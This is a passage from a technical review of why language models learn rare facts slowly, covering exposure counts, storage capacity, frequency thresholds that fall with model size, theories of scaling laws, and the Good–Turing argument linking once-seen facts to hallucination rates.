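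The best predictor was whether the model had some trace of the fact beforehand. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested for this by sampling 50 answers per term from the original model and looking for at least one correct identifier. Pairs with a trace took an average of 2.9 passes (about 15 exposures) to become correct, while the others took 11.4 passes (about 57 exposures). In a statistical model that also included frequency, a pair with a trace was 2.7 times as likely as one without to become correct in any given pass, averaged over training.

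Learning was also faster for terms with more disease annotations in the catalogue and for terms whose identifiers appeared more often in biomedical articles. How often the term itself appeared made no significant difference. An article that gives the identifier probably names the term too, so the identifier's count is closer to a count of how often the fact linking them appears.

Facts that were rare in the original training therefore tended to need more exposures during fine-tuning, even though the intervals between exposures were the same for all facts. The model may still have learned as much from each exposure to a rare fact. Facts that had already left a trace in the model had benefited from earlier exposures, and the extra exposures that the other facts needed may only have made up for the ones they had missed.

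## Why larger models learn rarer things

In the OLMo experiment with invented facts, an exposure raised the probability of the right answer more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one. There are two main explanations for why size helps with rare facts. The first is limited capacity, since a model can store only so much information in its parameters and common material takes priority. The second is interference, in which updates for other text overwrite what a small model has learned about a rare fact before the fact comes up again. With interference, a small model would learn more from the same exposures if they came closer together, whereas spacing would make no difference to what it finally learns if capacity were the only limit.

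### How much a model can store

In later research on invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured model capacity in bits. A fact with n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits, so an employer chosen at random from 263 companies takes about 8 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16. Each biography comes to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people, then used the loss on names and answers to calculate how many bits each model had stored.

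With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models at every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit, because that was too few exposures to fill the same capacity. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of about 3.8 million people after 1,000 exposures to each, but only 1.9 million after 100.

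By the same estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. But a real model also trains on a lot of other text. To imitate this, they took an eighth of the training text from the useful biographies and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the extra text. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored somewhat less than models with 100 exposures and no extra text.

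Interference probably explains this loss better than lack of room does. Most of the 100 million people appeared once or not at all, so the models stored almost nothing about them, and that information took up little room. When the extra text instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the models stored as much useful information as before. A model probably learns those 1,000 people soon, after which their biographies hardly change its parameters, whereas biographies of new people keep changing them. Starting every useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, apparently by helping the models tell the two kinds of text apart.

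### Thresholds in size and frequency

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies of 320,000 people. The biographies made up a fixed share of the text. Small models recalled almost none of the biographical facts, but above a certain size, accuracy jumped to more than 60%. This threshold was lower when the biographies made up more of the text.

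Accuracy depended on the biographies' share of the text in much the same way. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when the share was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily above 30%. Even at 30%, each person's biography made up only about one millionth of the text. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after 16 times as much training, when each person had appeared about 3,000 times.

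This experiment also bears on whether rare facts need more exposures, because only the facts' frequency changed. As Gu and colleagues lowered the biographies' share of the training data from 80% to 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to one over the share, so each biography needed about the same number of exposures. Below 40%, the number of steps rose faster than that, so a model of this size needed more exposures to each biography. At 25%, training took more than 2.9 times as long as a power law fitted to the larger shares predicted.

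Room is again not the whole explanation. At roughly 47 bits per person, the biographies contain about 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter they would easily fit in the model. Gu and colleagues argue that the web text competes for the same space. Suppose a model has capacity M, in bits, and the loss on web text falls as A/M^α when the capacity grows. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA/M^(1+α), while one more bit spent on a fact with frequency π lowers it by about π. The model minimizes its total loss by learning the fact only if

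$$\pi > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{1+\alpha}}.$$

Each extra bit of capacity used for web text helps less than the one before. In a large enough model, the next bit helps more if it stores a fact from the biographies. All the biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at the same model size, and accuracy jumped.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies, and found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The formula had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how the loss on web text fell with model size. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, and learning facts a thousand times as rare takes a model about 400 times as large. This is much more encouraging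 than the earlier forecast that a quintillion parameters would be needed.

If the threshold applies to each fact separately, removing some facts from the training data should help a model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. They kept a random quarter of the biographies but left biographies' total share of the training text unchanged, so each remaining person appeared four times as often. The model then got 23.5% of the full set right, nearly all of those that remained. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised this to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% brought it back to near zero.

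Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so a model's overall accuracy should rise gradually even if each fact has its own threshold. Gu and colleagues tested released models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA and, for each model, found the number of Wikipedia page views above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This number generally fell as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families.

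### Which features a small model keeps

Gu and colleagues' theory describes the best possible use of limited capacity but doesn't explain how training reaches it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out both for a small model that has to solve several tasks at once.

The model compresses each input to N numbers, where N is its width, and calculates its answer from those. The answer to each task depends on several features of the input, some of which matter more than others. No two tasks share a feature. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is

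$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where π_k is the frequency of task k and λ_{k,j} is the importance of its feature j.

Suppose there are two tasks with frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and feature j of either task has an importance of 1/j².

| Feature | Importance | Utility in the common task | Utility in the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.006 |
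| 4 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A model with a width of 4 keeps four of the common task's features and none of the rare task's. At a width of 5, it also keeps the rare task's first feature, which has a utility of 0.050, compared with 0.038 for the common task's fifth. If the list of features continues indefinitely, adding this feature removes about 61% of the loss on the rare task. The model doesn't keep the rare task's second feature until the width reaches 10.

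Huang and colleagues trained such models on 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. In the simplest version, where each task had a single feature, a model of width N learned the N most common tasks. Training narrow models for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help them with the tasks they had missed.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

To show how a rare feature loses its place, Huang and colleagues describe a single neuron that can point towards the common task's feature, towards the rare task's feature, or somewhere in between. An example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly towards the rare feature, and later examples of the common task turn it back. If the neuron starts at a small angle θ₀ from the common feature, then after G steps on the common task the angle is about

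$$\theta_G \approx (1-2\eta)^G\,\theta_0.$$

With a step size η of 0.01, 36% of the angle remains after 50 steps and 0.004% after 500. The neuron then has to relearn the rare feature almost from scratch at the next rare example. With two neurons, each can learn a different task, and the model retains the rare feature.

Once a wide model has captured nearly all of the signal from the common tasks, they no longer disturb its parameters much. Their gradient comes only from the part of the signal that the model has not yet captured, and its size is at most proportional to the square root of that part. If the uncaptured part shrinks to a hundredth, the upper limit on the gradient falls to a tenth. A narrow model never captures the whole signal, so the common tasks keep competing for every neuron. In this account, a model without enough room for the common tasks therefore also suffers the most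 interference from them.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of interference by changing the gap between exposures while keeping the total number of exposures the same. They withheld the rarest task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then included all the missed examples in one batch. After the longest gap, the rare task made up roughly 400 of the batch's 512 examples. Models of every width retained less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but the effect was much stronger in narrow models. They learned some of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide models retained enough for the next batch to add to it.

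The test has a confound. Longer gaps also mean fewer updates for the rare task, and an optimizer like Adam moves the parameters a limited distance in one step, however many examples have gradients that point the same way. Having fewer updates could cause some of the harm from long gaps, but it would not explain the decay between batches, which Huang and colleagues measured directly.

### Rare tasks in OLMo

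The researchers repeated the test in OLMo language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with one of two artificial tasks mixed in. In the first task, 100 randomly chosen tokens have a secret order. Each example gives two of them, followed by a label for whether the first comes before the second. The models saw only half of the 10,000 possible examples in training, and the researchers used the rest to test whether the models had learned the order or just memorized examples. The second task was similar but required adding numbers and starting again from zero after 99.

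Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. For the ordering task, the difference between sizes depended on how rare the examples were. With 10 to 100 examples in each batch of 4.2 million tokens, models of all sizes had about the same task loss once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, so the larger models were just learning faster. With one example per batch, each smaller model's task loss levelled off at a different value, while the larger models continued to improve. The small models had plenty of chances to learn, since one example per batch amounts to about 50,000 over the whole run, or ten passes through the training examples.

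The spacing of examples mattered too. When Huang and colleagues put 100 examples of a task in every hundredth batch instead of one in every batch, the loss on the task was higher, although the total number of examples was the same. Short gaps between the batches containing the task made almost no difference.

They also looked for interference in the gradients of the neurons most involved in the ordering task. They compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed these neurons with the direction that would improve the task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was almost exactly 0 in the billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. Ordinary text therefore disturbed these neurons much more in the small model. But the small model's average was positive, so the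 text pushed slightly towards the task more often than against it. The disturbance was erratic, unlike the steady erasure in the single-neuron example.

The artificial tasks also test rare skills rather than rare facts. Every example of the ordering task gives some information about the same hidden order, but a passage about one village library gives no information about another library's closing time. The experiment is good evidence that small models can fail to learn rare material because of how training works, but the frequencies at which they failed may not apply to facts.

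### Recalling scholarly references

Released models vary far more in size than models trained for experiments, but researchers can't control the released models' training text. Smith and colleagues tested 38 released models on recalling scholarly references on topics ranging from climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 16 of these models, with constants a = 1.48 for size (in billions of parameters), b = 0.46 for the number of publications, and c = −5.19.

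On this curve, an 8-billion-parameter model scores 0.25 on a topic with a million publications and 0.08 on one with a thousand. A model needs about 70 billion parameters to score 0.25 on the smaller topic. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding topic raises this to 60%. Much of the rest must come from differences in training, since models of the same size had scores that differed by as much as 0.23.

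The number of publications on a topic is a weak proxy for the frequency of any one fact, which may explain why this curve disagrees with the results of Gu and colleagues. On this curve, a model only has to double in size to make up for a topic being ten times as rare. Their measurements imply that it would have to be about seven times as large to learn facts ten times as rare. The two results would agree if a topic with ten times as many publications had only about 2.3 times as many mentions of each one. That is plausible, because new papers mostly add new titles to a field rather than more mentions of existing ones.

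Citation counts are closer to the frequency of a single item. Among the references that models got right, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the median fell by about 55% for every tenfold increase in size. This suggests that larger models recall less prominent papers. However, the medians combine all topics, and small models were right mostly about popular topics, where papers attract more citations, which could explain part of the difference.

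Smith and colleagues also use the curve to predict that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural dropout topic, but the published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model used to fit the curve, which had 405 billion parameters.

### Estimating size from knowledge

Li used the relationship in reverse, to estimate undisclosed model sizes from scores on *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the test with seven tiers of increasingly difficult questions. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the average score, and size explained 91% of the variation. The gain varied widely between tiers.

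| Tier | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 27.5 points |
| 4 | 29.7 points |
| 5 | 22.4 points |
| 6 | 7.7 points |
| 7 (hardest) | 2.2 points |

Increasing model size helped most on questions of medium difficulty. Most models can already answer the easiest questions, and nearly all still fail the hardest. This is what one would expect if each fact has a threshold and larger models pass more of these thresholds.

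Part of the strong correlation with size comes from how Li chose the questions. The reference models that define the tiers run from small to large, and Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller one got right and a larger one got wrong. This selects questions on which size helps. Li checked that the result did not depend on any one model, but that check does not address the choice of questions. Size also explained 90% of the variation in scores on SimpleQA, a factual test that other researchers designed without this selection. This is some evidence that the correlation does not come only from the selection, although only ten models had published results.

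Two other findings support the idea that facts take up room in a model's parameters. The first comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Their total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number of parameters used per token explained 41%. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less information per parameter than standard models, even though they used under 9% of their parameters at a time. Second, newer models did not know noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which could be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, it rose by about 2 points a month.

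The estimates of undisclosed model sizes are very rough. GPT-5.5's score corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and only two or three open models with a trillion parameters or more were available to calibrate the upper end. Some estimates for models of known size were far off, such as about 490 billion parameters for a version of Nemotron that has 70 billion. The estimate also drops when a model declines to answer. Li's method put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, and Li attributes the difference to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

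Li's results also cast doubt on common measures of how rare a fact is. Citation count and a related index of impact together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized a computer scientist. For example, 69% of the models recognized one researcher with 318 citations, probably because of the researcher's connection to IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system that many web pages discuss.

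### When extra size did not help rare facts

Gottesman and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern in models they trained on Wikipedia. Increasing the model size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer often appeared together, but hardly changed accuracy on rare facts. Their models reached 66% accuracy on the frequent facts in PopQA, but only 7.4% overall.

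A frequency threshold that falls as models grow can produce this result. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, a model six times as large could learn facts about eight times as rare, but many facts in PopQA are much rarer than the ones a small model knows. The larger models would improve on moderately common facts just below the old threshold but not on the rest. Huang and colleagues' larger models improved on rare tasks because the range of sizes was far greater and even the rare task appeared tens of thousands of times.

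The Wikipedia models also had too few exposures to the rarest facts for capacity to matter. They were trained on 3.6 billion tokens of text for at most six passes, so they encountered a fact from a single passage no more than six times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to use half of their capacity. OLMo-2-1B, which is about the same size as the largest Wikipedia model but was trained on about a thousand times as much distinct text, scored 13.9% on PopQA overall and 74% on the frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the overall difference to rare facts, which suggests that at this size, more text would help with rare facts before more parameters would.

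## Whether heavy tails explain scaling laws

The average loss of language models falls in a regular way as they get more parameters and more training text. A scaling law is a formula for this fall, usually of the form

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha_N}}, \qquad L(D) = L_\infty + \frac{b}{D^{\alpha_D}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L_∞ is the loss that remains however large N or D becomes, and researchers fit it along with a, b and the exponents. Each tenfold increase in size or data multiplies the removable part of the loss by the same factor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind described in 2022. They got exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, so ten times as much data leaves 43% of the loss that comes from limited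 data.

Heavy tails are a popular explanation for scaling laws. If models learn common things first, each increase in model size or data lets them learn rarer things, which contribute less to the average loss. The scaling law would then follow from the same imbalance in frequency that makes rare tokens and facts slow to learn.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory with three premises. Prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first. And the share of predictions that need the kth quantum follows a power law,

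$$\pi_k = \frac{k^{-(1+\alpha)}}{\zeta(1+\alpha)},$$

where ζ(1+α) only makes the shares add up to one. In this section α is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, not the whole exponent as in Zipf's law.

Suppose that each prediction needs just one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed. After a model has learned the n most common quanta, the fraction of the removable loss that remains is the total frequency of all the others:

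$$\sum_{k>n}\pi_k \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(1+\alpha)}.$$

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size exponent is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns a quantum after a fixed number of exposures, τ. D training examples contain about Dπ_k exposures to quantum k, so the rarest quantum the model learns is the one for which Dπ_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and the loss then falls as

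$$L(D)-L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}.$$

Hutter had already derived this data exponent in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), assuming that a single exposure is enough.

The table works through the case α = 0.24, a value that Michaud and colleagues estimated from a language model.

| Quanta learned | Removable loss remaining | Data needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 1 |
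| 1,000 | 17% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 5,200 |

The data exponent is 0.24/1.24, or 0.19. Halving the remaining loss takes 18 times as many parameters or 36 times as much data.

It is a strong assumption that every quantum needs the same number of exposures. It implies that rare quanta take more training steps to learn than common ones but no more exposures, as is true of rare tokens under gradient descent in the quadratic model. If forgetting doubled the number of exposures needed for each tenfold drop in a quantum's frequency, the data exponent would fall from 0.19 to 0.15.

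### Why token frequencies do not fit

The derivation requires an exponent above 1, so it does not apply if the quanta are vocabulary tokens with an exponent of exactly 1. At that exponent, the sum of 1/k over an endless list is infinite, so the frequencies cannot add up to one. A finite vocabulary avoids this problem but does not produce a power law. In the example vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each tenfold increase in the number of learned tokens cuts the unlearned share of the text by 20 percentage points, whereas a power law would divide that share by a constant factor.

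*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantization model predicts a size exponent of zero in this case, which clearly disagrees with real models. Measured token exponents are slightly below 1, so using them does not resolve the disagreement.

The list therefore has to consist of facts, phrases, skills or something similar rather than vocabulary entries, and the answer depends on which list we choose. For example, the measured exponent among the less common words in English books was about 1.7. That would make α 0.7 and the data exponent 0.41, about twice the value in the table.

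### Testing the list of quanta

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input specifies a subtask and contains 100 random bits, and the network has to predict whether the number of 1s in three positions is odd or even. The positions differ between subtasks, and the frequency of the kth subtask is proportional to k^(−1.4). The network learned each subtask rather suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, but the average loss fell smoothly, roughly following a power law.

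However, the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory predicts. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, not −1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as many steps but only 65% as many exposures. This may be because the networks were trained with Adam. The loss also fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. The faster learning of rare subtasks would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The loss also falls faster near the end because there are only 500 subtasks.

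For language, they used Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequencies of quanta fall with an exponent of 1.083. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one that contained continuations of number sequences. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, group size fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which gives the value of 0.24.

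This agreement is weak evidence. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial task the same method gave 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4. Small errors in α also matter, because halving the loss takes 18 times as many parameters if α is 0.24 but about 4,200 times as many if it is 0.083. The value of 0.083 is doubtful because the fit left out the irreducible loss L_∞. Barkeshli and colleagues included it and got nearly twice the exponent from the same models, which happens to bring the prediction closer to 1.24.

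Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that a smooth curve can consist of many small steps. Across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they recorded when the loss on each token had its main drop. They gave every drop the same average shape, kept only its timing, and added the drops together. The sum closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell as training steps, data or model size increased. Many drops came early and fewer came later, roughly following a power law. When they gave more weight to text whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen stretch of training, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

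These results support the idea that models work through a long list, but not necessarily the claim that frequency alone sets the order, since needing a long context was also associated with later learning. The individual steps are also less distinct than the theory assumes. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as tokens needing several quanta at once. They say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

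Another weakness is the assumption that the quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this ignores skills that build on other skills. A model may learn a common skill late because it first has to learn a rarer one.

Researchers still use the quantization model to reason about new designs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a network able to express more kinds of task should reach a lower loss on the same budget. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to training that repeats a limited amount of text, where extra passes add exposure to the rare skills already in the text but add no new skills. This would explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

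### From Zipf's law to a limit on learning

Dębowski reaches the same exponents without assuming anything about how a network learns. The argument starts from a list of items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 + α. By Heaps' law, with β = 1/(1+α), the chance that the next item is new after D items falls as D^(−(1−β)).

The next link is Hilberg's hypothesis that the total unpredictability of a text is a constant amount per token plus an extra part that grows as D^β. Dębowski derives this for an idealized text of statements about numbered yes-or-no facts. The first statement about fact 17 is unpredictable, but every later one must give the same answer. The extra unpredictability therefore grows with the number of distinct facts mentioned.

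A model trained on D tokens cannot know facts that those tokens never mention, so its excess loss cannot fall faster than D^(−(1−β)), however good the training method. A similar argument about how much information N parameters can hold gives a limit of N^(−(1−β)/β). In terms of α, these exponents are α/(1+α) and α, the same as in the quantization model. Here, though, they are only upper limits on how fast loss can fall, and the proof does not show that any real model reaches them.

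Estimates of β from a text-compression program are about 0.8, which puts ceilings of 0.20 on the data exponent and 0.25 on the size exponent. OpenAI's 2020 exponents, 0.095 and 0.076, are well below these ceilings, but they were probably too low because the fits left out the irreducible loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.37 and 0.35, are above the ceilings. Either β is smaller than 0.8 for Chinchilla's training text, or exponents fitted over a limited range do not show how the loss behaves as data and size keep growing.

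### Predicting the exponent from two measurements

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent without using token frequencies at all. They measure two properties of a text collection. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the amount of preceding text increases. With n preceding tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they find falls as n^(−δ). (They write β for this exponent, which is unrelated to Dębowski's.)

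The derivation compares signal with noise. Chance variation in a sample of D tokens produces spurious links with a strength of about D^(−1/2). A model can detect a real link over n tokens only if n^(−δ) is larger than this, so the usable context reaches back about

$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\delta)}$$

tokens. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that reach, the remaining loss depends only on what lies beyond it. Substituting n* into n^(−γ) gives

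$$\alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\delta}.$$

The researchers tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103.

| Collection | γ | δ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text extends the usable context 3.7-fold and cuts the removable loss by 35%. Models trained from scratch matched the theory's predictions well over most of the range that could be tested. The learning curves for different context lengths also fell onto a single curve after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

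This is the most precise of the predictions from text, but counting alone gives only δ. γ comes from the losses of trained models, because there are too many possible contexts to count. Different kinds of model gave similar values of γ, so it seems to be a property of the text. The tests were also limited to usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000.

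Rare items may also play a role in this theory, since a link between two rare tokens is also hard to detect in a small sample. But the theory suggests that adding text reduces the loss mainly by letting the model use longer contexts. An earlier experiment in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) supports this. It used sequences generated from an artificial grammar in which some rules were much more common than others, following a power law. When a network had to classify whole sequences, the rule frequencies determined the exponent, which was α/(1+α) as in the quantization model. When it had to predict the next token, the exponent depended on how the rules were nested, and the frequencies changed only the details of the curve.

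### Power laws without heavy tails

Barkeshli and colleagues removed the heavy tail from the training data. They built a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by moving from point to point along randomly chosen links. Each point has an average of 13 neighbours, all equally likely to come next, so no point is much more common than the rest. They trained small transformers to predict the next point, and the loss still followed a power law in both model size and the amount of training data. For data, the power law's squared error was about 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

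A heavy tail is therefore not necessary for a scaling law. But the exponents were much larger than those of real language models, and a power law is expected here because a program that estimates a fixed table of probabilities by counting has an excess loss proportional to 1/D. Its estimates get less noisy as the amount of data, D, grows, and the exponent is the same whether or not the entries in the table are equally common. A heavy tail may still explain why the loss falls so much more slowly for language.

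The researchers made the data gradually more like language. They first used text generated from counts of adjacent tokens, then text generated by small transformers trained on web pages, and finally the web pages themselves. The table gives average exponents for two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from counts of adjacent tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
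| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data exponent dropped most between the first two rows, where the data gained its heavy tail. The size exponent hardly changed there and dropped most when the text began to depend on longer contexts. This fits the view that uneven frequencies slow learning from data while richer structure makes size matter more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heavy tail, because the second dataset also had six times as many distinct tokens and hundreds of times as many links.

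Barkeshli and colleagues also tried a random network in which a few points had many more links than the others, and got results similar to those from the network with evenly spread links. But frequencies in the uneven network fell with an exponent of only about 0.5, which is far less uneven than Zipf's law. None of their experiments varied the exponent through the range around 1 while keeping everything else the same.

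### Overlapping representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) challenges the heavy-tail explanation of scaling with model size. The authors trained a small network to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature gets a vector of length m, and at most m of these vectors can be at right angles to one another. The network can handle features beyond the first m in two ways.

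A model can keep the most common features and ignore the rest, as in the quantization model and in the task experiments of Huang and colleagues. The loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too, with an exponent of about α, and otherwise it does not.

A model can instead represent all the features with overlapping vectors, an arrangement called superposition. Using one feature then slightly activates others. When many vectors share m dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this scaling whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The frequencies affected the loss exponent only when they were very uneven, with a power-law exponent above about 1.5. Superposition can therefore produce a scaling law when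 the frequency exponent is 1, where the quantization model fails.

In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the output layer's token vectors overlapped in roughly this way, and the loss fell with width as a power law with an exponent of 0.91. However, the larger models were usually deeper as well as wider. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the overlaps in the output layer do not show what limits the loss in the rest of the network.

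The result weakens the argument that the size exponent reveals a heavy tail, but rare features were still at a disadvantage in the small network. Common features got longer vectors with little overlap, while rarer ones overlapped more. Liu and colleagues also did not study the effect of data, so their result does not affect the link between frequency and the number of exposures.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the challenge to training time. They argue that the softmax function shrinks the gradients as a model becomes confident in its predictions, and that this alone makes the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3. Since models usually see new text at every step, the same exponent should apply to data. Uneven frequencies would then change the constants a and b but not the exponents. In four Pythia models, the fitted exponents for training time were between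 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also finds exponents close to one third in language models, but traces the effect to some components of the attention layers, not to the output layer.

Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory may be right at a different stage of training. The exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predict match early training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens and the statistics of the text matter more. Later, as the predictions sharpen, the loss falls faster and the exponent approaches one third. This would also explain why the random network gave an exponent of 0.75, since a model's predictions cannot become sharp when 13 neighbours are equally likely. Testing the claim about frequencies directly would require training models on text with different degrees of imbalance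 for long enough to reach the later stage.

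## Facts and passages that occur only once

However much text developers collect, some facts appear in it only once. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that the share of these facts, or monofacts, is a lower bound on how often certain language models make things up. They base this on a much older method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

### The Good–Turing estimate

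Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whom it mentions only once. If we pick one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 mentions the same person. The next statement from the same source would be compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999, so the chance that it concerns someone new is also about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

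If π_k is the frequency of fact k and the collection has n independent statements, the first sum below is the average chance that the next statement gives a new fact. The second sum is the expected share of statements in the collection whose fact occurs only once.

$$\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)^{n} \qquad\qquad \sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)^{n-1}$$

The sums differ by one in the exponent, so for large n they are nearly equal.

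The monofact rate is the number of monofacts (facts that appear only once) divided by the number of statements, not by the number of different facts. If 1,000 statements cover 300 people, 200 of whom are mentioned only once, the rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala imagine an ideal training set in which every document is true, states at most one fact, and is drawn independently from the same source. They make three main assumptions. First, the facts are arbitrary, so the training text doesn't help identify which unseen statements are true. Second, far more possible statements are false than true. Third, the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

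In the birthday example, about 20% of new statements would concern people the model has never read about. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so about 20% of the statements it generates are hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). With probability 1 − δ, the hallucination rate h satisfies

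$$h \;\ge\; m - c - \frac{3r}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

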